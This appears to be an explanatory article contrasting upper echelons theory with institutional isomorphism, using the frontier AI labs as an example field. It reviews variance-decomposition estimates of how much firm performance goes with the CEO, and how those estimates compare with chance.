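# Upper echelons theory versus institutional isomorphism in explaining what firms and AI labs do

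## Two explanations of what firms do

Upper echelons theory and the theory of institutional isomorphism are two explanations, both from the early 1980s, of why firms act as they do. According to upper echelons theory, a firm's choices reflect the values, experience and perceptions of its top managers. According to the theory of institutional isomorphism, firms that do similar work grow alike because they seek legitimacy with states, rivals and professions, whether or not the shared practices make them more efficient. The theories differ largely on whether a firm would act differently if someone else ran it. Anyone who wants a company to spend more on safety, for example, has to decide whether to try to influence the person at the top or the rules and habits of the whole industry.

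### From a leader's past to a firm's choices

The management scholars Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason set out upper echelons theory in 1984. In *Upper Echelons Theory*, a review of the work since then, Bekos and Chari (2026) describe the views it competed with. According to population ecology, which treats firms rather like species that an environment selects, and institutional theory, managers had little effect on what organisations did, because organisations change slowly and their surroundings constrain them. Other scholars derived strategy from the economics of the industry, which also left managers little to decide.

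Hambrick and Mason started from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people have limited knowledge and a limited capacity to work through it. The heads of large firms face far more information than anyone can process, so they attend to only some parts of the firm and its surroundings (a limited field of vision). They notice only a portion of what is there (selective perception), and give that portion a meaning by fitting it to what they already believe (interpretation). They base their choices on the resulting picture, and those choices affect how the firm performs.

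A manager's cognitive base and values do this filtering. The cognitive base, as Hambrick and Mason called it, is what the manager knows or assumes about future events, the available options and their consequences. Values are the principles by which the manager ranks those options and consequences.

Suppose a kitchen appliance maker's profits have fallen for a year. A chief executive who rose through production sees in the factory reports that each unit costs more to make than it used to, reads this as waste and closes a plant. One who rose through marketing learns from customer surveys that buyers find the range dated, and orders new models. Neither is being stupid or dishonest, and the facts about the firm are the same in both cases. Bekos and Chari report research with this pattern, in which managers from production and accounting stress efficiency, while those from marketing and research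 favour innovation and growth.

The abstract of *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) says that managers' backgrounds "partially" predict a firm's strategic choices and performance. *Upper echelons theory* (Hambrick, 2007) says that executives' experiences, values and personalities "greatly influence" how they interpret their situations. These claims are about different things, so both could be true. A leader's past might affect how he or she sees nearly everything and still predict the firm's results rather badly, because owners, budgets, law and luck also affect those results. Hambrick (2016), in the encyclopedia entry *Upper Echelons Theory*, concluded more confidently that whoever wants to understand strategy must understand strategists.

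The original theory was about the whole top team. Chief executives share power with the people who report to them, so Hambrick and Mason expected the team's make-up to predict more than the chief executive's alone. Whether it does depends on how the team works. Bekos and Chari note that many top teams are barely teams, because their members deal with the chief executive one by one and seldom decide anything together. *Upper Echelons Theory Revisited* (Oppong, 2014) relays an argument by Richard Priem and colleagues that the other members matter less as the chief executive grows more powerful and assertive. Much of the later research has followed only chief executives, who are easier to study because a firm usually has one at a time and the date on which one replaces another is public.

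### Age, career and education as stand-ins for beliefs

A proper test of the theory would begin by measuring what executives believe and value, but researchers can seldom get access to them. Smith, Smith and colleagues (1996) explain that Hambrick and Mason instead inferred experience and values from facts that anyone can observe. Bekos and Chari list seven kinds: age, the business function a manager came up through, other career experience, education, social background, financial position, and how mixed the team is on all of these. These facts appear in company filings and biographies, and two researchers who look up the same person's age will record the same number.

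Theorists had disagreed about whether chief executives take more or less risk as they get older. Serfling (2014) found that firms with older chief executives had less volatile share returns, spent less on research and development, and made more diversifying acquisitions. Risk was lowest when the chief executive and the next most influential executive were both older, and highest when both were younger.

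That regularity is useful, but it doesn't show what age stood for. It could be caution that grows with the years, too little time left in the job to see research pay off, more wealth to lose, or habits from an earlier era of business. Each would tend to produce the same correlation. So would a tendency of boards at steady, low-risk firms to hire older people, in which case the kind of firm would explain the choice of leader.

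Priem and colleagues, whose critique Oppong summarises, complained that research of this kind sacrifices validity, explanation and practical use. The first two complaints match the problem just described with age. Nobody knows exactly which belief or trait age stands in for, so nobody can explain how it affects the firm. The third concerns what happens when a board acts on the findings. If it replaces an old manager with a young one because it has read that young managers innovate, it also changes the team's experience, tenure and education, and in some countries it breaks the law on age discrimination.

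Some researchers have tested whether demographic traits are good proxies for how managers think. Kilduff, Angelmar and Mehra (2000), in *Top Management-Team Diversity and Firm Performance*, studied 159 managers on executive courses who ran 35 simulated firms. Differences in how team members thought affected the firms' performance, and performance affected those differences in turn. But the study found no evidence that demographic diversity affected its measures of diversity in thinking. This is direct but limited evidence against using demographic proxies. With 35 teams, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be distinguishable from chance, so a modest link could have gone undetected, and results from a course simulation may not apply to real top management teams.

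Pitcher and Smith (2001), in *Top Management Team Heterogeneity*, studied the top teams of one global financial services company for eight years. They compared the teams' diversity of thinking with four common proxies for it: variety in age, time on the team, industry experience and business function. Some proxies were more accurate than others, but the distribution of power within the team confounded all of them, because a team whose members think differently may still do what one of them wants. Pitcher and Smith think this helps to explain why earlier studies of mixed teams so often contradicted one another or found nothing.

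The psychology behind upper echelons theory is also in some doubt. Hambrick and Mason relied on a 1958 study by DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon as evidence of selective perception. In that study, executives who read the same business case tended to pick out the problems of their own department. *Managerial Discretion*, a paper on how much freedom of choice leaders have, cites three later replications that found little support for the effect. It also notes that several scholars have called for a moratorium on using demographic traits as stand-ins for psychological ones. The paper instead recommends keeping the stand-ins, which do predict what firms do, and putting more effort into finding out why.

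Poor stand-ins can also make leaders look less important than they are. Suppose that a chief executive's caution correlates at 0.5 with how little the firm spends on research, and that age correlates at 0.4 with caution. If age affects spending only through caution, a study of age will find a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Squaring the correlations shows that caution accounts for 25 percent of the variation in spending, and age for 4 percent. A researcher who had only the ages would conclude that leaders hardly mattered. So a weak result for age or education is poor evidence that leaders make no difference, and even a strong result wouldn't reveal much about which of a leader's beliefs influenced the firm.

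### Why organisations in a field are so alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained what organisations do by the pressures around them. Both had written dissertations about variety disappearing, DiMaggio on cultural organisations in nineteenth-century New England and Powell on American book publishing as it passed from family firms to corporations. The abstract of their paper *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000) opens with the question "What makes organizations so similar?" Max Weber had thought that bureaucracy spread largely because markets rewarded it. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since replaced markets as the main cause. Paradoxically, they argued, sensible people who try to change their organisations make them more and more alike.

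This happens within an organisational field, by which DiMaggio and Powell meant the firms that do similar work, together with their suppliers, customers, regulators and professions. A field forms as these organisations deal with each other more often, as some come to dominate and others form alliances, and as the amount of information they must keep up with grows. Bakeries in separate valleys that rarely deal with each other may do the same work without belonging to a field.

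Three kinds of pressure then make the members alike. Coercive pressure comes from law and from dependence on others, such as a government that funds them. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because firms that don't know how to succeed copy firms that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose practitioners carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next.

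Ordinary competition can also make firms alike. Powell (2023) begins with this case in his summary of the theory in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture given forty years after the original paper. He argues that organisations in the same niche become similar where competition is fierce and selection on performance is intense. Institutional pressures come in only where those conditions are absent and the field is well structured. Similarity alone therefore does not prove that firms are seeking legitimacy.

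DiMaggio and Powell observed institutional isomorphism at WNET, New York's public television station, as Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. The Reagan administration had cut deeply into the government funding the station relied on, and WNET had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure. DiMaggio and Powell describe how consulting firms spread a few models of organisation across the country, and WNET came to resemble other broadcasters. A different head of the station might have hired other consultants or moved more slowly, but would have faced the same cuts and quite possibly received the same advice.

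Powell has since said that if he were reviewing the 1983 paper today, one of his objections would be that its opening question exaggerates how few kinds of organisation there are. He also asked whether similar mechanisms might produce differences as well as sameness. The paper did not set out to explain differences.

### Explaining differences and explaining a common level

Upper echelons theory mainly explains why firms differ, while isomorphism mainly explains what they share. Suppose five firms in one field spend 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 percent of their budgets on safety. The chief executive of the firm at 2 percent thinks the risks are overblown, the one at 4 percent worries about them constantly, and either of them, put in charge of one of the middle firms, would move its spending to 2 or 4 percent. Leaders then account for every difference among the five firms, but not for why spending is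 around 3 percent or why no firm spends 15. That explanation has to come from what the firms have in common, perhaps a law that requires little, rivals whose budgets each firm watches, and engineers who learnt in the same places how much spending is normal.

Both theories can therefore be right about different things, but a researcher who studies only these five firms will see evidence for just one. The usual measure of how much firms differ is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The mean is 3, the distances are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the variance is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. All of this variance is associated with differences in leaders. Now suppose a new law adds five percentage points to every firm's spending, or the researcher adds five firms from a second field, where the norm is 15 and leaders again account for every difference between firms.

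| Firms compared | Safety spending, % of budget | Variance | Share that goes with leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms in one field | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.4 | 100% |
| The same five after the law | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 0.4 | 100% |
| The original five and five from a second field | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 14, 15, 15, 15, 16 | 36.4 | about 1% |

The law more than doubles average spending but does not change the leaders' share of the variance. Adding the second field cuts that share from 100 percent to about 1 percent, because the variance between the fields is 36 and the variance within them is only 0.4. The leaders are no weaker than before, so a percentage for their influence means little unless the reader knows which firms the researcher compared.

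A researcher shouldn't assume that leaders cause the differences between firms and that the field causes their common level. Firms also differ in size, owners and history, and when each firm has had only one leader, any of these factors explains the five figures equally well. The firms may also have reached a common level independently, perhaps because each worked out that spending beyond 4 percent buys very little safety. To tell whether the field is responsible, a researcher needs to compare it with another field, another country or the same field before a change in the law, for example. Schneiberg and Clemens, who surveyed the methods of institutional research, judge that such studies have had considerable success in capturing the influence of fields on firms, but less in identifying the mechanism behind it.

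The two theories do overlap on one quantity, the spread among firms. DiMaggio and Powell described firms becoming more alike over time. If the five firms had once spent 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, the variance would have been 2, and the move to 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 would have removed four-fifths of it without changing the average. Leaders might account for all of the spread at both dates, but there is much less of it at the later one. If the firms kept converging, leaders would eventually have no spread to account for, unless they had unusual freedom to ignore the pressure to conform.

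The answer to the opening question also depends heavily on which different person one has in mind. Swapping leaders among the five firms changes a firm's spending by two points at most. A leader from far outside the field might try for 15, but boards rarely hire such people. Harrison reports that in 1979 Powell saw Yale management students, who came to campus in jeans and vivid colours, change into white shirts and navy jackets before interviews with consulting firms. If a field picks its future leaders partly for their fit, the field may be the reason one chief executive differs little from the next, even where each has real power over the firm.

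### The frontier AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The field around these labs includes their chip and cloud suppliers, their customers, regulators in Washington, Brussels and elsewhere, and the research profession that the labs all hire from.

In December 2026 Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet. These three companies have the strongest models available to the public. Elon Musk heads SpaceX, whose AI division grew out of his company xAI. Alexandr Wang leads AI work at Meta under its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Mustafa Suleyman does the same at Microsoft under Satya Nadella. Liang Wenfeng runs DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, which he founded. Several of these people have worked together. Altman and Musk were among the founders of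 OpenAI, Amodei led research there before co-founding Anthropic in 2021, and Hassabis and Suleyman were two of DeepMind's three founders. Because founders or co-founders still run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, it is hard to separate the leader's influence from the company's at these labs, as it is at the five firms above.

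## Estimating how much of a firm's performance goes with its CEO

A researcher can begin to separate a leader's effect on performance from the firm's once the firm has had more than one leader. If profits under one chief executive (CEO) differ from profits under the next, and changes in the economy and the industry don't explain the difference, the change of CEO may be part of the reason. Variance decomposition makes this comparison across hundreds of firms at once. It divides the variation in an outcome among year, industry, firm and CEO, and researchers call the CEO's share the CEO effect.

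Studies usually measure performance as return on assets (ROA), a year's net income divided by the firm's assets. A firm with $10 billion of assets and $500 million of net income has an ROA of 5 percent. With this method, researchers don't have to guess which of a leader's traits matter, as they do when they study executives' age or education, because the CEO effect includes anything about a person that shows up consistently in the results. For the same reason, the method can't show which belief or habit was responsible.

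### Adding year, industry, firm and CEO in turn

The researcher first assembles 10 to 20 years of ROA for a large number of firms and records who ran each firm in each year. One firm in one year is a firm-year, and the model treats the ROA of each firm-year as a sum:

ROAᵢₜ = m + Yₜ + Iₖ + Fᵢ + Cⱼ + eᵢₜ

m is the average for the whole sample. Yₜ is how far all firms together were above or below that average in year t, Iₖ is how far industry k usually is from it, and Fᵢ is how far firm i usually is from its industry. Cⱼ is how far results under CEO j usually are from the firm's own average, and eᵢₜ is the remainder.

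The researcher then adds the terms to the model one at a time and credits each with the additional variance the model explains. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, did this with 20,348 firm-years of data covering 1,399 US firms and 3,627 CEOs between 1993 and 2012.

| Terms in the model | Variance explained so far | Added by the newest term |
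|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Year, industry | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| Year, industry, firm | 37.6% | 25.8% |
| Year, industry, firm, CEO | 55.6% | 18.0% |

The CEO effect in these data is therefore 18.0 percent, and 44.4 percent of the variance remains unexplained. Before running the model, Quigley and Graffin removed every firm that had only one CEO throughout the period. For such a firm, Fᵢ and Cⱼ cover the same years, so the model can't separate their effects. The same rule would exclude Anthropic, which has had only one CEO. They also removed CEOs who served a single year, because Cⱼ would fit that year's result perfectly, whatever caused it.

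Because variance is in squared units, 18 percent of it is a larger effect than it may sound. The standard deviation of ROA in this sample was 7.64 percentage points, which makes the variance 58.4. The CEO effect is 18 percent of that, or 10.5, and the square root of 10.5 is 3.2. Knowing who the CEO was typically moved the model's prediction up or down by about 3.2 points, compared with an average ROA of 4.6 percent. For the firm with $10 billion of assets, that is $320 million a year. Some of this is chance, and researchers dispute how much.

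### Why the order of entry matters

When Quigley and Graffin entered the CEO first instead of last, the CEO effect rose from 18.0 to 52.8 percent. This happens because few CEOs run more than one of the firms in such a sample, so a firm's average ROA is the average of its CEOs' results, weighted by how long each served. Once the model includes every CEO's average, the firm and industry terms add almost nothing. In the table above, industry, firm and CEO together add 9.3 + 25.8 + 18.0 = 53.1 percent, only slightly more than the CEO term adds when entered first.

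The 18.0 and 52.8 percent are the least and the most that this model can attribute to CEOs. The gap between them mostly reflects lasting differences among firms. Suppose one retailer earns 10 percent under each of three CEOs and its rival earns 4 percent under each of three others. The model attributes the whole difference in earnings to the firms if the firm is entered first, but to the six CEOs if the CEO is entered first, even though neither retailer's performance changed when one CEO replaced another.

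Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, argue that context should enter the model before the CEO or at the same time, because context depends less on the CEO than the CEO does on context. This is reasonable for a manager who joins an established company, but less so for a founder, whose early choices may have created strengths that the model counts as context.

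### The main US estimates

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor made the first estimate of this kind in 1972. They studied 167 firms over 20 years and measured performance by return on sales, which is net income divided by revenue. Weiner (1978) repeated their analysis on a slightly later period, and Wasserman, Nohria and Anand (2001) applied much the same method to return on assets (ROA). Mackey (2008) argued in *The effect of CEOs on firm performance* that faults in the earlier work systematically understated the importance of CEOs. Crossland and Hambrick (2007) compared three countries in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, and the table includes their US results.

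| Study | Firms | Period | Outcome | CEO effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberson and O'Connor | 167 | 1946–1965 | Return on sales | 14.5% |
| Weiner | 193 | 1956–1974 | Return on sales | 8.7% |
| Wasserman and colleagues | 531 | 1979–1997 | ROA | 14.7% |
| Mackey, replication of Lieberson and O'Connor | 520 | 1992–2002 | ROA | 12.9% |
| Mackey, expanded sample | 520 | 1992–2002 | ROA | 23.8% |
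| Crossland and Hambrick | 108 | 1988–2002 | ROA | 13.4% |
| Crossland and Hambrick, maximum likelihood | 108 | 1988–2002 | ROA | 30.4% |

Crossland and Hambrick's full breakdown is 3.6 percent for year, 11.8 for industry, 19.1 for firm and 13.4 for CEO. These add up to 47.9 percent, which leaves 52.1 percent. (Quigley and Graffin print 47.9 as the unexplained part, but it is the sum of the explained parts.) According to Hambrick and Quigley, Crossland and Hambrick entered all the terms at once and set aside any variance that two or more terms shared. If so, part of the 52.1 percent is shared rather than unexplained.

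Fitting the model by maximum likelihood instead more than doubled the estimate for the same firms. Hambrick and Quigley suspect that the higher figure is inflated. The method assumes a random sample, but Crossland and Hambrick had picked US firms to match German ones. It also ignores that each CEO belongs to a particular firm.

Most of the estimates fall between 10 and 20 percent, and scholars have cited that range in support of opposite conclusions. The organisational theorist James March called the top executives of large corporations "virtually interchangeable", while Hambrick wrote in 2007 that they have considerable influence. Lieberson and O'Connor wavered between the two views. The estimates, once converted to points of ROA, make March's description hard to accept unless most of the measured effect is due to chance or to something else that coincides with a CEO's years in office.

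The CEO's share also depends on the period. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, followed US firms for 60 years and found a CEO effect on ROA of 7.8 percent for 1950–1969, 10.8 percent for 1970–1989 and 15.7 percent for 1990–2009. Over the same three periods, industry's share fell from 16.1 to 3.5 percent, and the standard deviation of firms' ROA rose from 3.7 to 11.6 points. By the conversion used above, the typical difference that went with a CEO grew from about 1 point to about 4.6. But the unexplained share also roughly doubled, from 22.9 to 46.7 percent, so profits became harder to explain in general.

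A single estimate from a 20-year panel can hide shorter-term changes in the CEO effect. *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?* (Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues, 2024) splits the years 2003 to 2017 into periods before, during and after the global financial crisis. In both the United States and China, the CEO effect on accounting measures of performance fell during the crisis and then recovered, while the effect on a stock-market measure rose and then fell.

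### Judging CEOs against what they inherited

In the standard procedure, a firm's average includes the years of the very CEO whom the researcher wants to judge. Hambrick and Quigley illustrate the problem with a firm observed for 20 years, during which neither the economy nor the industry changes. CEO A earns an ROA of 4 percent for five years, CEO B earns 8 percent for ten years, and CEO C earns 4 percent for the last five. The firm's average is

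(5 × 4 + 10 × 8 + 5 × 4) ÷ 20 = 6 percent.

B is 2 points above that average and C is 2 points below. But B raised the firm's return from 4 percent to 8 percent, and C lost those 4 points. Comparing B with the average understates her gain because half of the years in the average are her own.

The longer a CEO's improvement lasts, the more it raises the firm's average, and the more a comparison with that average understates her contribution. If C had also earned 8 percent, the average would be 7, and B would be only 1 point above it.

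Hambrick and Quigley's alternative, which they call CEO in context, judges a CEO against the firm as inherited and against rivals in the same year. They applied it to 830 CEOs of 315 US firms between 1992 and 2011, a total of 4,866 firm-years, in four steps:

1. They enter the calendar year, as before. It explains 2.5 percent of the variance in ROA.
2. In place of a fixed industry average, they enter the ROA of the firm's industry in that particular year, leaving out the firm itself. This adds 6.9 percent.
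3. In place of the firm's 20-year average, they enter two facts from before the CEO started. One is the firm's average ROA over the previous two years. The other is how highly investors valued the firm relative to its industry, measured by the ratio of the market value of its shares to their book value. Together these add 12.1 percent.
4. They take the 78.5 percent of the variance that is still unexplained and see how much of it goes with individual CEOs. The answer is 49.1 percent, and 0.785 × 0.491 gives a CEO effect of 38.5 percent.

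The change of method can reverse the assessment of an individual CEO. When Louis Gerstner took over IBM in 1993, its ROA had averaged −4.4 percent over the previous two years. It averaged 5.2 percent over his nine years. ROA was 9.0 percent when his successor, Sam Palmisano, took over, and it averaged 9.4 percent during his tenure. IBM's average over both tenures was 7.4 percent, so the standard procedure put Gerstner 3.7 points below expectation, in the bottom quarter of all CEOs in the sample. CEO in context put him 6.0 points above expectation, in the top tenth. Both methods gave Palmisano a positive score.

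Hambrick and Quigley find the second assessment of Gerstner more logical because he is widely credited with saving the company. It is the more natural reading of his record, but his reputation is a weaker check on the method because it rests largely on the same profits that went into the model. Hambrick and Quigley also found that the CEO effect was largest in industries that give executives the most freedom, as theory predicts.

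### Three estimates from the same data

Hambrick and Quigley also applied two older methods to their sample, so the differences below cannot come from the choice of firms or years.

| Method | Year | Industry | Firm | CEO | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One term at a time, CEO last | 2.5% | 9.2% | 29.8% | 16.3% | 42.2% |
| Multilevel model | 2.1% | 3.2% | 24.2% | 20.4% | 50.2% |
| CEO in context | 2.5% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 38.5% | 40.0% |

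Entering the CEO last assumes that anything lasting about a firm belongs to the firm, even if a CEO created it. A multilevel model treats yearly results as nested within CEOs, CEOs within firms and firms within industries, and estimates how much results vary at each level. This fits the structure of the data better, but it still compares each CEO with the firm's record over the whole period, including the years after he or she left. CEO in context assumes that the profit and valuation a CEO inherits capture the firm's own contribution, and attributes any other consistent difference to the CEO.

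That last assumption is strong. Firm and CEO together account for 46.1 percent of the variance in the top row and 50.6 percent in the bottom row, so most of the increase in the CEO's share corresponds to a fall in the firm's. Hambrick and Quigley deny that their method automatically shifts variance from the firm to the CEO. They argue that if CEOs mattered little, the firm effect would shrink but the CEO effect would also be small.

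Their own regression gives a reason for doubt, because each extra point of inherited ROA raises the ROA expected of the new CEO by only 0.26 points. If two firms in one industry earn 4 and 12 percent year after year, whoever runs them, inherited profit predicts only 0.26 × 8, or about 2.1, points of the 8-point gap. The firms' valuations before each succession would probably account for some of the other 5.9 points. The method credits whatever remains to the CEOs, though none of them changed anything. The worked example of CEOs A, B and C counts each CEO's starting point in full, so it makes the method look better than the regression does.

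The choice of method matters just as much for other measures of performance. The three methods give 13.6, 14.2 and 35.5 percent for return on sales, and 15.6, 22.3 and 46.4 percent for the market-to-book ratio.

Researchers can also separate a CEO's effect from the company's by checking whether good results follow executives who change firms. Hambrick and Quigley report that Mackey found a CEO effect of 29.2 percent among 51 firms whose CEOs had led two or more companies. But CEOs whom a second company wants to hire are unlikely to be typical.

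Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, in *CEO Effects on Firm Value and Its Components*, used executives' moves to link firms in a larger sample. Without control variables, their CEO effect was 32 percent of the variance in ROA when they entered all terms at once and 65 percent when they used the moves. Their ROA is earnings before interest, tax and depreciation divided by assets, which differs slightly from the measure used above. Both models leave 27 percent of the variance unexplained, so the second estimate is higher because of how that model assigns the variance that the terms share. The first model leaves a further 32 percent unassigned to any single term, and the second assigns nearly all of that to the CEOs.

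### Trends that CEOs merely live through

With all of these methods, a trend can look like a CEO's effect. Suppose that demand for a firm's only product spreads slowly, so that its ROA climbs by one point a year from 2 to 9 percent while ROA in the rest of the industry stays flat. One CEO serves the first four years, when ROA averages 3.5 percent, and another serves the last four, when it averages 7.5 percent. Neither affects profits. The variance over the eight years is 5.25, and the variance between the two tenures is 4, so 76 percent of the variation in this firm's ROA goes with its CEOs. Comparing the second CEO's results with what she inherited doesn't fix the problem, because the firm averaged 4.5 percent in the two years before she arrived, and she still seems to have added 3 points.

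A measure of the trend before she took over would detect this case. Hambrick and Quigley tried such measures, for both ROA and the share price, and their results hardly changed. This is some reassurance about trends that were already under way, but not about trends that begin after the CEO arrives, which no earlier measure can detect.

The largest check on CEO in context is *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the original study and then applied its method to 33,996 firm-years, seven times as many. It broadly confirmed the large CEO effect, but found a smaller industry effect and a larger firm effect. It also used adjusted R-squared, the share of variance a model explains, corrected for what its number of variables would explain by chance. This correction markedly reduced the CEO effect, which was still about a third of the variance.

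So the high estimate isn't peculiar to one sample. But repeating the method can't solve the problem of trends, because a trend that is mistaken for a CEO effect in one sample will be mistaken for one in the next. The correction for chance doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose CEOs have no influence but good and bad spells last, so that a firm's ROA correlates at 0.5 with its ROA a year later, at 0.25 two years later, and so on. In a model with no other variables, the corrected CEO effect would still be about 42 percent if every CEO served three years, and about 18 percent if every CEO served ten. The effect is larger for the shorter tenure because three years often fall within a single good or bad spell, whereas ten years usually cover several, which partly cancel out.

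Keller and colleagues did find that the CEO effect tended to be smaller where tenures were longer and where firms were larger. Lasting spells would produce the pattern for tenure, but it could also arise because steady firms keep their CEOs for longer, or because boards quickly dismiss CEOs whose results are unusually bad. Whatever the cause, short tenures make estimates for individual CEOs less accurate. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025), which studied all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022, describes this error as severe.

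Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, addressed the problem more directly with a multilevel model that allows for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's result to resemble the last. They conclude that recent findings of a much larger CEO effect are spurious. The 38.5 percent estimate from CEO in context is one such finding. But they also reject the claim that the effect is almost indistinguishable from chance. On this evidence, the CEO effect is probably real, but the highest estimates should not be taken as measures of what CEOs cause.

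The CEO effect is also hard to estimate because decisions take time to affect profits. Quigley and Graffin give the examples of a CEO who launches a product developed under a predecessor and of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches at General Motors. When they matched CEOs with results one year later, the CEO effect rose slightly, but with a delay of two or three years it fell substantially. Hambrick and Quigley suggest leaving out each CEO's first year because it mixes the old leader's work with the new one's.

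Another test is whether knowing the CEO helps predict results that were not used to fit the model, which a passing trend should do badly. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* notes that virtually all earlier studies fitted and judged their models on the same data. According to *Contextualized CEO Effect*, recent tests on new data suggest that the effect is negligible. That paper adds written information about CEOs' careers and their firms' situations, which raises the share of variance predicted in new data by 3.54 percentage points. The gain is significant but small next to estimates of 16 or 38 percent.

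### CEOs compared with the rest of the top team

The estimates so far leave out the executives who report to the CEO. If a gifted finance chief arrives and leaves with a CEO, the finance chief's work becomes part of the estimated CEO effect. Hambrick and Mason expected the whole team to matter more than the CEO alone, so it would be useful to separate the CEO's contribution from those of the other executives.

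Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance*, included 2,687 CEOs and 11,501 other top managers from 2,213 US firms in the same model, using data from 2004 to 2017. They analysed six groups of industries separately and averaged the results. CEOs accounted for 9.8 percent of the variance in ROA and the other managers together for 7.4 percent. The difference is suggestive at best, since one as large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100. CEOs accounted for more than twice as much as their colleagues in wholesale and retail trade (12.1 against 5.1 percent), but for less in a group of health, legal and similar services (6.8 against 9.0).

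These CEO effects are lower than most of those above partly because the researchers entered CEOs and other managers in the same model. Each group is credited only with the variance that the other cannot explain, so a good year that a CEO and her team share is credited to neither. The comparison may also overstate the other managers' effect relative to the CEOs', because there are more than four other managers for every CEO and each person added to a model explains a little more variance by chance.

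Bolinger and colleagues then separated managers whom the current CEO had hired from those who were already there. The CEO's hires accounted for 5.7 percent of the variance and the others for 1.9 percent. Among CEOs with up to three years in the job, the figures were 2.7 and 1.7 percent. Among those with more than six years, they were 5.4 and 0.3 percent. The share attributed to the CEOs themselves did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers infer that CEOs gain indirect influence over time through the people they appoint. Another possible explanation is that long-serving CEOs have hired more of the team. The study could not tell whether each of those managers had become more influential or there were just more of them.

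## Checking a CEO effect against chance

Adding executives to a model raises the variance it explains even if none of them has any influence, because the model fits each executive's average to whatever happened during their tenure. Part of every estimated CEO effect is therefore due to chance. Since 2014, researchers have disagreed about whether that part is modest or nearly all of it.

### Why random numbers produce a CEO effect

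Suppose someone draws a firm's ROA out of a hat every year for six years and gets 3, 9, 6, 1, 4 and 7 percent. One CEO serves the first three years and another the last three. Their averages are 6 and 4 percent, and the firm's is 5. The squared distances of the six results from 5 add up to 42, and the difference between the two CEOs' averages accounts for 3 × 1² + 3 × 1² = 6 of that. The calculation therefore attributes 14 percent of the variance to the CEOs, even though neither had any effect on the results.

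Other draws would give other figures, but over many draws the average would be 20 percent. Once the average is fixed, six results can vary in five independent ways, and random variation spreads evenly over all five. The second CEO gives the model one more number to adjust (a parameter), which absorbs one of the five. When the outcome is pure noise, then, each group of variables explains on average

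share = parameters the group adds ÷ (observations − 1).

In a 2014 paper, *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects*, Markus Fitza, then a management professor at Texas A&M University, tested how large a CEO effect chance alone could produce. He took data on large US firms from 1993 to 2012, kept every firm, industry, year and CEO in place, and replaced each ROA with a random number. Quigley and Graffin report that the real data gave a CEO effect of 17.7 percent, while 100 sets of random numbers gave an average of 13.3 percent. Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent could clearly be distinguished from chance. The lower figure is 17.7 minus 13.8, the top of his 90 percent confidence interval for the random result. According to Carrier Management (2015), an insurance trade magazine, he explained that CEO tenures of about four years are too short for good and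 bad luck to even out.

Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise on their own 20,348 firm-years. The formula reproduces what they found for every term in the model.

| Term | Parameters added | Share by the formula | Share in their simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 20 − 1 = 19 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Industry | 213 − 1 = 212 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Firm | 1,399 − 213 = 1,186 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| CEO | 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 | 11.0% | 11.0% |

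The last row subtracts the number of firms because a firm's average and the averages of all but one of its CEOs determine the remaining CEO's average. Their 11.0 percent is lower than Fitza's 13.3 percent mainly because they removed CEOs who served only one year. When they put these CEOs back, the random figure rose to about 13.0 percent and the real one rose from 18.0 to 19.5 percent.

The formula also helps catch mistakes. Fitza listed 2,634 CEOs at 1,425 firms over 19,746 firm-years, which should have given (2,634 − 1,425) ÷ 19,745, or 6.1 percent. Quigley and Graffin suspected a typographical error in the number of CEOs. Since 2,634 ÷ 19,745 is 13.3 percent, he may have listed the number of CEO parameters instead of the number of CEOs.

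### Correcting for the number of CEOs

Quigley and Graffin accept that random numbers produce a CEO effect, but not that one should subtract it whole from the real one. They use adjusted R-squared, which charges the model for each parameter. With n observations and p parameters beyond the overall average, it is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − 1 − p).

Their model has 3,645 such parameters. With random numbers, it explains 18.0 percent of the variance before adjustment and 1 − 0.820 × 20,347 ÷ 16,702 after, which is zero apart from rounding. With real data, it explains 55.6 percent before adjustment and 46.0 percent after. The adjustment lowers the CEO's share of the variance from 18.0 to 13.0 percent in the real data and from 11.0 percent to zero in the random data.

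Fitza's subtraction removes more because all the variance in his random data was noise. If the model explains 46 percent of the variance in ROA, only 54 percent can be noise. The CEO parameters then account for about 0.54 × 11.0 = 5.9 points by chance, and 18.0 − 5.9 leaves 12.1 percent, close to the adjusted figure. He also subtracted the top of a confidence interval, which is reasonable for testing whether an effect exists but poor for estimating its size.

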